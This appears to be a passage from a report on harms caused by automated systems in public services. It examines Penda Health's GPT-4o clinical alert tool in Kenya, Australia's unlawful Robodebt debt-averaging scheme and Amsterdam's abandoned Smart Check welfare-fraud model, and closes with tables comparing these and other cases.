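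Penda calls its tool AI Consult. Clinicians had to press a button to use the first version, and they did so in 47 percent of visits between July and September 2024. The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs by itself:

1. The clinician fills in one part of the record, such as the diagnosis, and moves on to the next.
2. The software sends the notes so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Its instructions include a summary of Kenyan guidelines and examples of suitable warnings.
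3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
4. Green means no concern. Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, but the clinician can then leave the plan unchanged.

Much of the work went into deciding when to run the check and what should trigger a red alert. Penda considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and felt uncomfortable reversing it. In early tests, red alerts appeared whenever the patient's history lacked some detail. Penda made the threshold more lenient because people start to ignore a warning that appears all the time.

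Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public (2026) that on any other day she would have missed an infant's heart defect and sent him home. She credits the tool with helping her, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

### The randomised trial

The trial ran from April to July 2025. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to have access to AI Consult and 51 to work without it. Interviewers phoned patients 3 and 14 days after their visit. A treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with the same problem, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Physicians judged each case without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

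Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) whose clinicians did not. But the two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. At one clinic, clinicians with the tool saw 1,088 patients and the others saw 401, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the tool prevented about 5 failures per 1,000 patients. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures to 1 more, so the tool may have had no effect. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, which is a reason for some suspicion, although this kind of adjustment is standard when researchers randomise clinicians instead of patients.

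The trial was only large enough to reliably detect a halving of failures, from 2 percent to 1 percent. It may also understate what the tool can do. The trial began four days after the earlier study's rollout ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group had probably just spent weeks learning from the tool's warnings. Penda added no incentives to use the tool, and its regular audits may have left fewer mistakes to catch than in an average clinic.

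Six patients died during the trial and 27 went to hospital, and reviewers linked none of these events to the tool. This is reassuring about common harms, but the trial was too small to rule out rare ones. If an event never occurs in n cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. For 4,693 patients, that limit is roughly 1 in 1,600. Across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, it would mean up to about 250 serious events.

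An expert panel rated 92 percent of 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2 percent as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 percent of these cases, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent. The panel considered 72 percent of their choices unjustified. Since nearly all the advice was good, most of the unjustified choices were presumably to ignore it or follow only part of it.

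The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the tool was outside its remit. Ethics committees and an independent safety board oversaw the trial, but in ordinary use patients probably depend mainly on Penda's own quality team.

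### Fewer errors in the notes

The earlier study ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025 in 15 of the clinics. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each clinic. For the rest, it ran silently so Korom and colleagues could see what it would have flagged. They report 39,849 visits in total, although their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

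From March onwards, clinicians with the tool made fewer errors of every type:

| Type of error | Reduction (95% interval) | Fewer visits with an error, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% (22–41) | 88 |
| Choice of tests | 10% (1–19) | 36 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7–24) | 55 |
| Treatment | 13% (7–18) | 72 |

These figures imply that reviewers found a diagnostic error in about 35 percent of visits where clinicians didn't have the tool, and a treatment error in about 57 percent.

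In February, clinicians who had the tool made about 4 percent fewer treatment errors, a difference that could be due to chance. They left a red alert unresolved in 35 to 40 percent of visits, about as often as clinicians who could not see the alerts. The software also slowed down when many people used it at once, and Penda had to rewrite part of it. In March, Penda began seven weeks of coaching. Clinicians discussed real cases in which a colleague had acted on a warning, and managers told each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20 percent, while it stayed near 40 percent among clinicians who could not see the alerts. The clinicians who ignored the most alerts did not improve.

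Patients reported no clear difference. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of those whose clinician had the tool did not feel better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. Penda reached fewer than 40 percent of patients for this follow-up. Patients' reports may also be a poor measure of quality. People who had received an unsuitable medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere than people who had received only suitable ones, perhaps because they had wanted a prescription.

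The median visit also took longer with the tool (16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0 without it), which adds up to nearly 60 extra hours per 1,000 visits. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, so the delay may have been temporary.

OpenAI funded this study, chose the physicians who rated the notes, and took part in the analysis, which is a good reason to look for confirmation elsewhere. The trial provides some, since its panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and also rated diagnoses and treatment plans as better when clinicians had the tool.

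### What a reader of notes can miss

Both panels judged care from the clinicians' notes. A tool that prompts clinicians to write more could improve the notes without improving the care. By the end of the 2025 study, clinicians with the tool were writing about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for those without it.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), Abaluck, Pless and colleagues looked for this problem at two clinics in Nigeria. Community health workers examined 660 patients, wrote a plan for each and revised it after receiving comments from a language model. A physician then examined and treated each patient and rated both versions of the plan, usually without knowing which one was revised.

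The health workers said that the comments improved care in 95 percent of visits. But the physicians who had met the patients found an error in 64 percent of the original plans and 63 percent of the revised ones. Slightly fewer of the revised plans left out a needed medicine, and slightly more included a useless test.

Academic doctors who only read the notes saw more improvement than the treating physicians did. They reviewed 59 cases, chosen largely because the treating physician had seen serious harm or a big difference between the plans, and found errors in 63 percent of the original plans and 48 percent of the revised ones. For the same patients, the treating physicians saw a drop of less than 4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Either group could be right. Much of the disagreement was about high blood pressure. The academic doctors may have known more about its long-term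 risks, while the treating physicians may have doubted that more aggressive treatment would work for a patient they had met.

The health workers were also poor at telling good advice from bad. About 53 percent of the model's recommendations would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 58 percent of the third that they followed.

This makes it likely that some of the improvement at Penda was only in the notes, but it doesn't show that all of it was, because the two settings differed. Nigerian community health workers train mainly for outreach and basic care, and Penda spent a year adapting its tool and then coached its staff to use it.

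### Errors removed and errors introduced

*From model failure to system harm* recommends separate counts of harmful advice, its acceptance by clinicians and its effects on patients. The 2024 audit has the data to do this for the first version of AI Consult. The model gave potentially harmful advice in 78 of every 1,000 visits, and in 46 of those 78, some or all of the advice reached the final notes. In 80 of every 1,000 visits, the tool reduced a risk that had been present in the clinician's first notes. Follow-up reviews found no patients injured by the bad advice.

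The balance can be written as:

net gain = B − w × h × a

Per 1,000 visits, B is the number in which the tool reduces a risk, h is the number with harmful advice, and a is the share of that advice which clinicians accept. The weight w is how serious an introduced error is relative to a removed one. If both are equally serious, w is 1, and the audit's figures give a net gain of 80 − 1 × 78 × 0.58, or about 35 visits.

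The gain would disappear if the introduced errors were on average about 1.8 times as serious as the ones removed, or if the model gave harmful advice in about 14 percent of visits instead of 8. It would shrink to about 2 visits per 1,000 if clinicians accepted all of the harmful advice. That possibility is worrying because clinicians accepted 58 percent of that advice, while the tool reduced only about a fifth of the risks in their first notes.

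Nobody has published the same count for the second version. The 55 diagnostic and 72 treatment errors avoided per 1,000 visits in the 2025 study are net figures, because the reviewers counted every error in both groups, including any that the tool had caused. The two numbers cannot be added, since one visit can contain both types of error. Even if half the improvement was in the notes and not in the care, the tool would still have prevented more errors than it caused. But most such errors probably have no effect that a patient would notice within two weeks, given that the trial's best estimate was only 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000.

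Newer models than GPT-4o should give harmful advice less often, but clinicians may trust them more and so accept more of the bad advice that remains. Penda designed the tool to make switching models easy, and each switch would need a new audit. Long use could also erode clinicians' skills, as Agweyu and colleagues warn. But during the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the first check came up red fell from 45 to 35 percent among clinicians with the tool, which suggests that they were learning to avoid common mistakes.

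### From 16 clinics to 1,000

In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI committed $50 million in funding and technology to primary care in 1,000 African clinics and their surrounding communities (OpenAI, *Horizon 1000*, 2026). The programme, Horizon 1000, is a pilot with a target date of 2028 (Cullinan, *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions*, 2026). It starts in Rwanda, with Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria next (HLTH, *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions*, 2026). The announcement came about a year after the United States shut down USAID, its foreign aid agency (Adegoke, *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*, 2026). The clinics may therefore be under even more pressure to save money and staff than Penda was.

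The partners planned to work out with African leaders how best to use the technology, according to Reuters' *Gates and OpenAI team up for AI health push in African countries* (2026). Kenya's health ministry had approved the 2025 study at Penda, but that was a much narrower decision than adopting a tool across a health system. The announcement came five months before the trial's results. An opinion article, Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*, warns against announcing success before the evidence is complete.

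The budget averages $50,000 per clinic. The model cost Penda about 4 cents per patient, so a clinic with Penda's average of 25,000 visits a year would spend around $1,000 a year on it. Other costs probably matter more. Penda already had electronic records, its own technical staff and managers who could coach clinicians every week. Its tool had made little difference without the coaching.

Language is another obstacle. The published examples of Penda's notes are in English. According to CyberPeace's *AI and the New Global Divide*, a summary of the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), most AI tools work well in English and a few other major languages but are far less reliable in the rest, which is dangerous in healthcare.

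Instructions about medicines are especially vulnerable to mistranslation because one wrong word can reverse their meaning. For example, a translation could turn "stop taking this if you bleed" into "take this if you bleed", and a clinician who does not read the patient's language could not catch the mistake. Models can misread local usage even in English. In 14 of the 1,469 visits in the 2024 audit, the model confused a drug name or an abbreviation. In one case, it read "FGC" as "female genital circumcision", when Penda's clinicians use it to mean "fair general condition".

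Evidence from Rwanda is more encouraging. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), models did slightly worse in Kinyarwanda, the national language, but still outperformed local clinicians and cost less than a five-hundredth as much per response. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a similar comparison in Kenya, reports the drop in Kinyarwanda as 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale.

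These were written cases, though, and an average can hide rare but dangerous answers. A drop of 0.25 points could mean that every answer became slightly worse, or that one answer in 16 fell from the best score to the worst. The latter would add about 62 very bad answers per 1,000. If all of them were harmful and were added to the 78 in the audit, the total would be 140, just enough to cancel the gain calculated above. A clinic that works in a less common language therefore needs to know how often the model fails badly, as well as its average score.

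### The cost of not deploying

During the 2025 study, a young adult with chest pain and a rapid heartbeat died after seeing a clinician who did not have access to AI Consult. The tool was running silently and had raised several red alerts about the patient's heart and lungs, which the clinician could not see. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen also died, after seeing a clinician who did have access. The tool had recommended oxygen, but red alerts did not always appear on the screen in the first weeks, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Korom and colleagues judged that correct use of the tool might have prevented both deaths.

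If the trial's best estimate is right, using AI Consult in all of Penda's visits would prevent about 2,000 treatment failures a year, and waiting a year for better evidence would mean losing that benefit. The plausible range is from 5,200 fewer failures a year to 400 more. The model itself would cost about $16,000 a year. In the trial, patients in the AI group each spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics, which was more than the model cost to run.

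Waiting therefore carries its own risks at Penda, although the trial did not prove a benefit and could not exclude rare serious harm. Detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided against extending the trial because of cost and logistics. A larger programme could gather this evidence as it expands by randomly choosing which clinicians get the tool first, as Penda did. A programme with 1,000 clinics would reach 100,000 patients with 100 from each, though it would need somewhat more because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results.

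## Welfare checks in Australia and Amsterdam

When clinicians ignored AI Consult's warnings, Penda Health changed the software and coached its staff. Australia's Department of Human Services also had early evidence that its system worked badly. In 2014 it compared debts calculated by a new method with debts its staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95 percent differed. It still used the method between 2015 and 2019 to claim money from about 433,000 people who had received welfare benefits, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Amsterdam's welfare office took great care to build a fair model for choosing which applications to investigate, but it found in a live pilot that the model was still unfair and dropped it in 2023.

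Most of the evidence on Robodebt comes from a royal commission (a public inquiry that can compel evidence), which reported in July 2023. The 95 percent figure appears in a summary of its findings released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

### How averaging creates a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so that people get help in the weeks when they have little or no income. The tax office had a different kind of record, the total that an employer had paid someone over a longer period, often a whole financial year. The Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how the department used these totals:

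1. It compared the employer's total with the income the person had declared.
2. If the two differed, it told the person to go online and explain.
3. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or simply confirmed the total, the software spread the total evenly over the fortnights in the employer's stated period.
4. Wherever this average was more than a claimant may earn before losing benefit, the software recorded an overpayment. The department then demanded the money, often with a 10 percent penalty.

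A student might earn A$2,600 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then stop work and claim benefit for the other sixteen fortnights of the year. She correctly reports earning nothing while on benefit. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year. The software averages this over 26 fortnights, so it treats her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight for which she declared nothing.

The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. In a simplified example, the benefit is $500 a fortnight, a claimant can earn $400 a fortnight without losing any of it, and each further dollar earned reduces it by 50 cents. Someone earning $1,000 in a fortnight would be due $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $400), or $200.

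| Per fortnight | Ten fortnights at work | Sixteen fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,600 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | not claimed | $200 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $300 |

The apparent overpayment is $300 × 16, or $4,800, and the penalty brings the demand to $5,280, though she owes nothing. If the employer had reported that she worked only ten fortnights, the same calculation would have given $2,600 for each of those fortnights and nothing afterwards. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year.

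Averaging can also hide real debts. Under the same rules, a man who claims all year and earns $800 every second fortnight should lose $200 of benefit in each of those 13 fortnights, or $2,600 in total. His average is $400 a fortnight, at which he would lose no benefit. The method could therefore understate debts as well as overstate them, but only errors against the claimant led to a demand for money.

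Income averaging was less risky for people with steady earnings. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, which summarises an expert report to the Royal Commission, points out that many people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have stable earnings. Students were especially at risk because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. Before Robodebt, the department seldom used averaging, and when it did, it usually had the claimant's agreement and other evidence that the income was regular, which made averaging a reasonable shortcut.

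### Claimants had to disprove the debt

For years, the department had compared tax records with claimants' declarations and used the mismatches to choose about 20,000 files a year for review. An officer then checked each file, contacted the claimant and, if necessary, asked employers for details of individual payments. Under Robodebt, the employer's total was enough to establish a debt unless the claimant could disprove it.

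Many people could not prove their past income. The reviews went back up to five years, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some claimants did not want a former boss to know they had been on benefits. The staff who set up the system left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. The planned savings depended on minimising human involvement.

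Other people had moved and never saw a letter. In the department's 2015 pilot, about 60 percent of recipients did not respond, a much higher share than was assumed in the budget. Under the full scheme, the department raised averaged debts against people who did not respond. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files it had previously reviewed in a year. By 27 January 2017 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those subject to the online system.

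The department defended its record by reporting that about 80 percent of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt. Critics called this a 20 percent error rate, but that understated the errors, because the 80 percent included everyone who had failed to disprove a debt. The student in the example would have counted as a success. After the department changed the process in February 2017, about 48 percent of people who received a letter had no debt raised against them. The changes may have affected this figure in several ways, but it suggests that whether someone "owed" money depended partly on how easily they could respond to the letter.

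The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion, an average of about $4,100 per person. It recovered about $751 million from 381,000 people, according to Federal Court judge Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The government took the money from current benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. The mothers of two young men who had died by suicide gave evidence to the Royal Commission, which was confident that there had been other such deaths. The commission did not estimate how many, because nobody could reliably gather the figures.

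The scheme also lost money. The government had announced it as the largest part of a package that would save $1.7 billion over five years, and later extensions raised the budgeted savings from Robodebt to $4.77 billion. It saved about $406 million and cost $971 million to run and wind up, a net loss of $565 million. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer questions.

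### The legal advice

The department received warnings before the scheme began that averaging was unlawful. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advised that debts calculated this way might not comply with the legislation. In February 2015, officials told two ministers that the plan would need a change in the law. One of them, Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, approved further work on the plan.

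By 3 March the draft proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary. The plan had not changed, but officials had removed the reference to averaging and written that the new approach would not alter how the department assessed income. Cabinet approved the plan without the legislation that the lawyers had said it needed.

There were at least four more occasions on which the department could have stopped:

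- **Tribunal rulings.** In 2016 and 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside debts because averaging could not prove them. The department corrected those cases and carried on with the rest. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore.
- **The Ombudsman.** In early 2017, the official watchdog for complaints about government asked whether the scheme was lawful. The Department of Social Services at first withheld the 2014 advice, then supplied it with a false explanation. Ministers later cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was sound.
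- **A consultants' report.** PricewaterhouseCoopers had almost finished a critical report on the scheme in 2017, but the department never took delivery of it.
- **Outside lawyers.** In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible. Social Services paid the bill but never had the advice finalised or acted on it.

The government changed its policy only after two claimants took it to court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, confirmed that averaged income could not by itself establish a debt. The department took more than a month to give this opinion to its minister, who announced on 19 November that averaging alone would no longer be enough to establish a debt.

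Lewis and Jones report in *Robodebt royal commission findings revealed, individuals referred for criminal prosecution* that Commissioner Catherine Holmes concluded Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal" and described the affair as one of "venality, incompetence and cowardice". The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. For automated decisions, it recommended that agencies offer a clear route to review, explain the process in plain language, and publish their rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. It also proposed a body to audit such systems. An expert with access to Robodebt's rules could have found the fault in the student's case with a few lines of arithmetic.

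### Compensation and findings of misconduct

The government refunded the money it had taken and cancelled the remaining debts in 2020. It then settled a class action for about $112 million. The Royal Commission later uncovered documents that claimants' lawyers had not seen, and two claimants sought to reopen the settlement, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation, which Beach approved on 23 June 2026.

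SBS reports that about 125,000 people have registered for a share of the compensation, an average of $3,800 each before the litigation funder takes its commission. People who repaid an unlawful debt can choose a fixed $1,750 or apply for more with evidence of their losses. Compensation for psychiatric illness is capped at $50,000. Close relatives and partners of people who died can also claim if the debt contributed to the death and they became ill as a result. In *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, the Department of Social Services said it expected the first payments before the end of 2026.

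In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reported findings on six people referred by the Royal Commission. It found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a senior official in Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services while officials were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer either of them for prosecution because key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial. It found that the other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

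These findings are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. The Royal Commission had concluded that Morrison, by failing to ask why the legal advice had apparently reversed, allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, says the new investigation cleared him of this. Three months later, Beach quoted the Royal Commission's criticism with approval and called the scheme an "abrogation of ministerial responsibility". They disagree largely because they were answering different questions, since a minister can fail in his duties without being corrupt. Beach was also approving a settlement, so no trial had tested what individual officials knew.

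### Was this a well-intentioned deployer?

A well-intentioned deployer aims to benefit the people its system affects. The Department of Human Services existed to support people who needed an income, but Robodebt's purpose was to recover money from them. Its defenders could argue that collecting genuine overpayments keeps the welfare system affordable and fair to taxpayers. That aim is legitimate, but it benefits claimants only indirectly, and public statements at the time were not about helping them. In January 2015, Morrison called himself a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The Royal Commission heard that welfare fraud was minuscule, and it criticised ministers for conflating fraud with honest mistakes.

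Robodebt also supports a wider objection, that describing deployers as well-intentioned makes budget cuts and wilful blindness seem respectable. Every welfare agency has a benevolent mission, so the mission is not evidence that a particular scheme is well-intentioned. The shortage of money may also be a political choice. In Australia, ministers wanted savings from the welfare budget, and the pressure to deliver them helps explain why officials rushed. Calling this "resource pressure" risks obscuring the ministers' decision.

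An organisation can also choose not to find out whether it is acting lawfully, and many of its members can then truthfully say they did not know. In January 2017 the acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging. The Royal Commission found that Kathryn Campbell, the permanent head, had the work stopped because she worried that the Ombudsman would learn the scheme was unlawful. It inferred that the department's chief lawyer did not recommend independent advice because her superiors did not want to hear the answer. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found no corrupt conduct by either woman.

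It then becomes hard to say who was responsible, because ministers relied on departments and department heads relied on their lawyers. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* reports that the anti-corruption investigation found Morrison had failed to notice the misleading advice because of shortcomings in the departments. The independent MP Andrew Wilkie (2026), who had raised the alarm in 2016, said the investigation's findings were hard to reconcile with the harm to people facing "a system that assumed guilt". On this view, talk of good intentions makes things worse because it leads reformers to focus on better software and testing, when the scheme needed ministers and officials who would face consequences for breaking the law.

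Most of this objection is right, but it doesn't require us to give up the category. Saying that a deployer meant well describes its aim and does not excuse what it did. Australian law also separates the two. In 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government would certainly lose the claim for unjust enrichment, which depended on whether it had a right to the money. The more serious claim, misfeasance in public office, covers officials who know they are breaking the law and hurting people, as well as those who are recklessly indifferent to whether they are.

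Intentions also varied between people and over time, so a single label for the whole department would hide real differences. The Royal Commission found no evidence that the two officials who developed the idea in 2014 knew it was unlawful. Neither was a lawyer, and they had misread a section of the Social Security Act that allows averaging in narrow circumstances. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her managers in early 2016 and wrote to Campbell a year later. Renée Leon, who replaced Campbell, misled the Ombudsman about how certain the legal position was, but the Royal Commission did not find that she handled the litigation or the Solicitor-General's opinion in bad faith.

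A deployer's response to bad news is a better guide to its intentions than its mission or statements. According to the Royal Commission, Robodebt's unfairness, cruelty and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017. Beach also thought the case for misfeasance was stronger from that year. From then on, at the latest, Robodebt does not count as the work of a well-intentioned deployer. Even its first version is doubtful, because its main aim was to save money and the department already had the 95 percent result. The intentions of Kenya's health ministry are also open to question, because it launched its premiums days after a written warning, although it had hired the consultants who gave the warning.

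Robodebt should not count as an example of harm caused by well-intentioned deployers, but it is still useful evidence about the harms that safety work might miss. Its users, like the American hospital's, were authorised staff, so screening for malicious users would not have stopped them.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam's case is much closer to the definition. Dutch authorities had already seen the harm a bad system could do. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* recounts a national scandal over childcare benefits in which an algorithm played a leading role. The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, and the government resigned. In Rotterdam, another algorithm ranked welfare recipients using details such as their clothing and how well they spoke Dutch.

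According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, Amsterdam tried from 2021 to show that a city could use AI to look for welfare fraud and still treat people fairly. Its system, Smart Check, assessed new applications and sent suspicious ones for further investigation. Here too the aims were mixed, since the city wanted both to prevent fraud and to protect citizens' rights. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw documented the project in 2025. MIT Technology Review published its account as *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025).

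The city chose a type of model that people can inspect, called an explainable boosting machine. In its simplest form, it adds up a separate contribution from each trait:

score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each x is a fact about the applicant, and each f is a curve that the software learns from past cases. A curve can rise, level off or fall as x increases, whereas an ordinary weighted sum adds the same number of points for each extra unit of x. An official can still plot every curve and see which facts raised a given applicant's score. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a consultant's summary of the reporting, says that Smart Check used 15 criteria, none of them a sensitive trait.

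Smart Check left out sensitive traits, but the city still found bias against migrants and men when it tested the model. The American hospital's software had similarly disadvantaged Black patients without using race. The city responded to the bias by reweighting Smart Check's training data so that some past cases counted more than others.

An invented example shows how one common form of reweighting works. Suppose the model learns from 1,000 old investigations. Of 400 into people with foreign nationality, 200 found a problem, and of 600 into Dutch nationals, 180 did. The rates are 50 and 30 percent, and the overall rate is 38 percent. The gap may partly reflect whom investigators chose to examine and how hard they looked. To remove it, each case gets a weight equal to the number of such cases we would expect if both groups had the overall rate, divided by the actual number:

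| | Actual cases | Expected at 38% | Weight of each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign nationals, problem found | 200 | 152 | 0.76 |
| Foreign nationals, no problem | 200 | 248 | 1.24 |
| Dutch nationals, problem found | 180 | 228 | 1.27 |
| Dutch nationals, no problem | 420 | 372 | 0.89 |

Both groups now have a problem rate of 38 percent in the weighted data, so the model is less likely to give high scores to traits common among foreign nationals.

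When the city then tried the revised model on real applications, it was biased against Dutch nationals and women instead. The weights in the example provide a plausible but unproven explanation. Cases in which investigators found a problem with Dutch nationals count for more than before, which raises the scores of other people who resemble those Dutch nationals. If new applicants differ from the people in the old files, the correction can easily overshoot. Weights that equalise nationalities also do nothing to keep men and women equal, and may disturb an existing balance between them.

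### Caseworkers and the decision to stop

Ending the pilot left the decisions with caseworkers, who may also be biased. This made the process fairer only if the caseworkers treated applicants more evenly than the model did.

A fair comparison would be difficult. The city would have to compare the share of honest applicants investigated in each group, which requires knowing how many applicants were honest, including those nobody suspected. The most reliable way to find out is to investigate a random sample of all applicants, but that subjects many honest people to the intrusion the city is trying to reduce. The results of a small pilot would also be uncertain. Suppose it covers 200 honest women and 200 honest men, and the model flags 30 percent of the women and 22 percent of the men. The gap is 8 percentage points, but the 95 percent margin of error is about 9 points, so the true gap could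 be zero. A pilot large enough to settle the question would wrongly flag more people.

The investigation, republished by the Pulitzer Center, reports that Amsterdam found the system neither fair nor effective enough in the pilot. Fast Feed's summary of the article adds that there were doubts about whether the system was proportional, meaning whether its benefit justified investigating so many people.

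When serious problems are rare, even a good model can flag more people wrongly than correctly. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 applications contain something seriously wrong. A model that catches 30 of them and wrongly flags 20 percent of the other 960 applicants would send 222 people for investigation, of whom 192 had done nothing wrong. Making the model equally accurate for men and women would spread those 192 investigations more evenly without reducing their number.

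### Did the safeguards fail?

Smart Check can be read as a failure of responsible AI in the case where it had the best chance of working. The city used a model it could inspect, left out sensitive traits, consulted claimants and outside experts, looked for bias and corrected it. The model still treated real applicants unfairly. If the city had stopped checking after the correction, its documents would have been reassuring even though the system was biased. The pilot also did some harm to people applying for a basic income, because the city discovered the fault by testing the model on them. Critics can add that the project started from suspicion of poor people, and that adjusting the weights could not have changed this.

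On the other reading, the pilot was the safeguard that worked. Its purpose was to find faults that earlier checks had missed, and it found one before the city relied on the system for everyone. We don't usually call a drug trial a failed safeguard when it shows that a drug doesn't work. The city then published enough for others to learn from. It gave reporters several versions of the algorithm and data on how it had judged real applicants. The inquiry into Robodebt, by comparison, had to use legal powers to obtain more than 958,000 government documents.

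The second reading better explains what happened in Amsterdam, but the first is right about what other deployers should conclude. The tests before the pilot did not predict how the model would behave, so an agency that can afford those tests but not a live trial has little basis for confidence in its model.

A pilot protects people only if its results can stop the project. Australia also ran a pilot, in 2015, and 60 percent of the people in it did not respond. Staff drafted a brief for the head of the department, but it never went to her in writing. The Royal Commission thought she had either preferred to hear the results orally or not heard them at all because her staff were afraid to deliver bad news. The department started the next stage on 1 July, as planned.

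Good intentions are probably only part of the reason Amsterdam acted differently. By the time the Australian pilot ended, the savings from Robodebt were already in the national budget, and cancelling the scheme would have left a gap that ministers had to explain. Amsterdam had spent a great deal of time and money on Smart Check, but its officials had just watched a benefits scandal bring down a national government. They may have seen continuing with a biased model as a greater political risk than stopping, and a city that cared less about its claimants might have stopped for that reason alone.

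## What the cases share and where they differ

Amsterdam dropped its welfare model after a pilot, while Australia kept Robodebt running for more than four years. The table compares these two cases and the other seven on the same five questions.

| Case | What the deployer wanted | What was scarce | What the system computed | Who bore the errors | What ended or limited the harm, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
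| American hospital | Extra care for complex patients, lower costs | Places in the programme | Future cost of care | Black patients sicker than their scores implied | Outside researchers exposed the fault in 2019 |
| WFP in Lebanon | Food for the neediest families | Food parcels | Predicted spending or food consumption, or checklist points | Needy families that looked better off | Emergency cash for most dropped families, at least 8 months later |
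| Kenya's premiums | Health cover for all, and contributions to fund it | Income records, money | Household income | Poor households with signs of a higher income | Nothing yet, over 2 years after launch |
| England's grades | Fair grades, steady national results | Exam results, time | Each school's likely spread of grades | Strong pupils at schools with weaker past results | Public protest, within 4 days |
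| Wisconsin's warnings | More students finishing school | Help for students at risk | Chance of graduating on time | Wrongly flagged students, disproportionately Black and Hispanic | Withdrawal 6 months after a press report and 11 years after launch |
| Tessa | Prevention of eating disorders | Helpline staff | Replies to messages | People with eating disorders who asked about food | One user's screenshots, within a day, but at least 5 months after the software changed |
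| Penda Health | Fewer clinical errors | Doctors | Warnings about clinicians' notes | Patients whose clinicians accepted bad advice or missed good advice | Monitoring and coaching, about a month after launch |
| Robodebt | Savings on welfare | Staff time, and money ministers wanted to save | Average fortnightly income | Claimants with irregular earnings | A court challenge, after more than 4 years |
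| Amsterdam | Less fraud, fair treatment | No clear shortage | Need for investigation | Dutch nationals and women in the pilot | The city's own pilot, before full use |

Researchers, reporters or judges happened to document these cases, so they cannot show how common such harm is. Failures that nobody notices may leave no record, and people seldom investigate systems that work well. The cases are more useful for working out how the harm came about.

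### Five causes

Most of the cases have more than one cause.

| Cause | Clearly present | Present to some extent |
|---|---|---|
| A proxy parts from the goal | Hospital, Kenya, England, Robodebt | Lebanon, Amsterdam |
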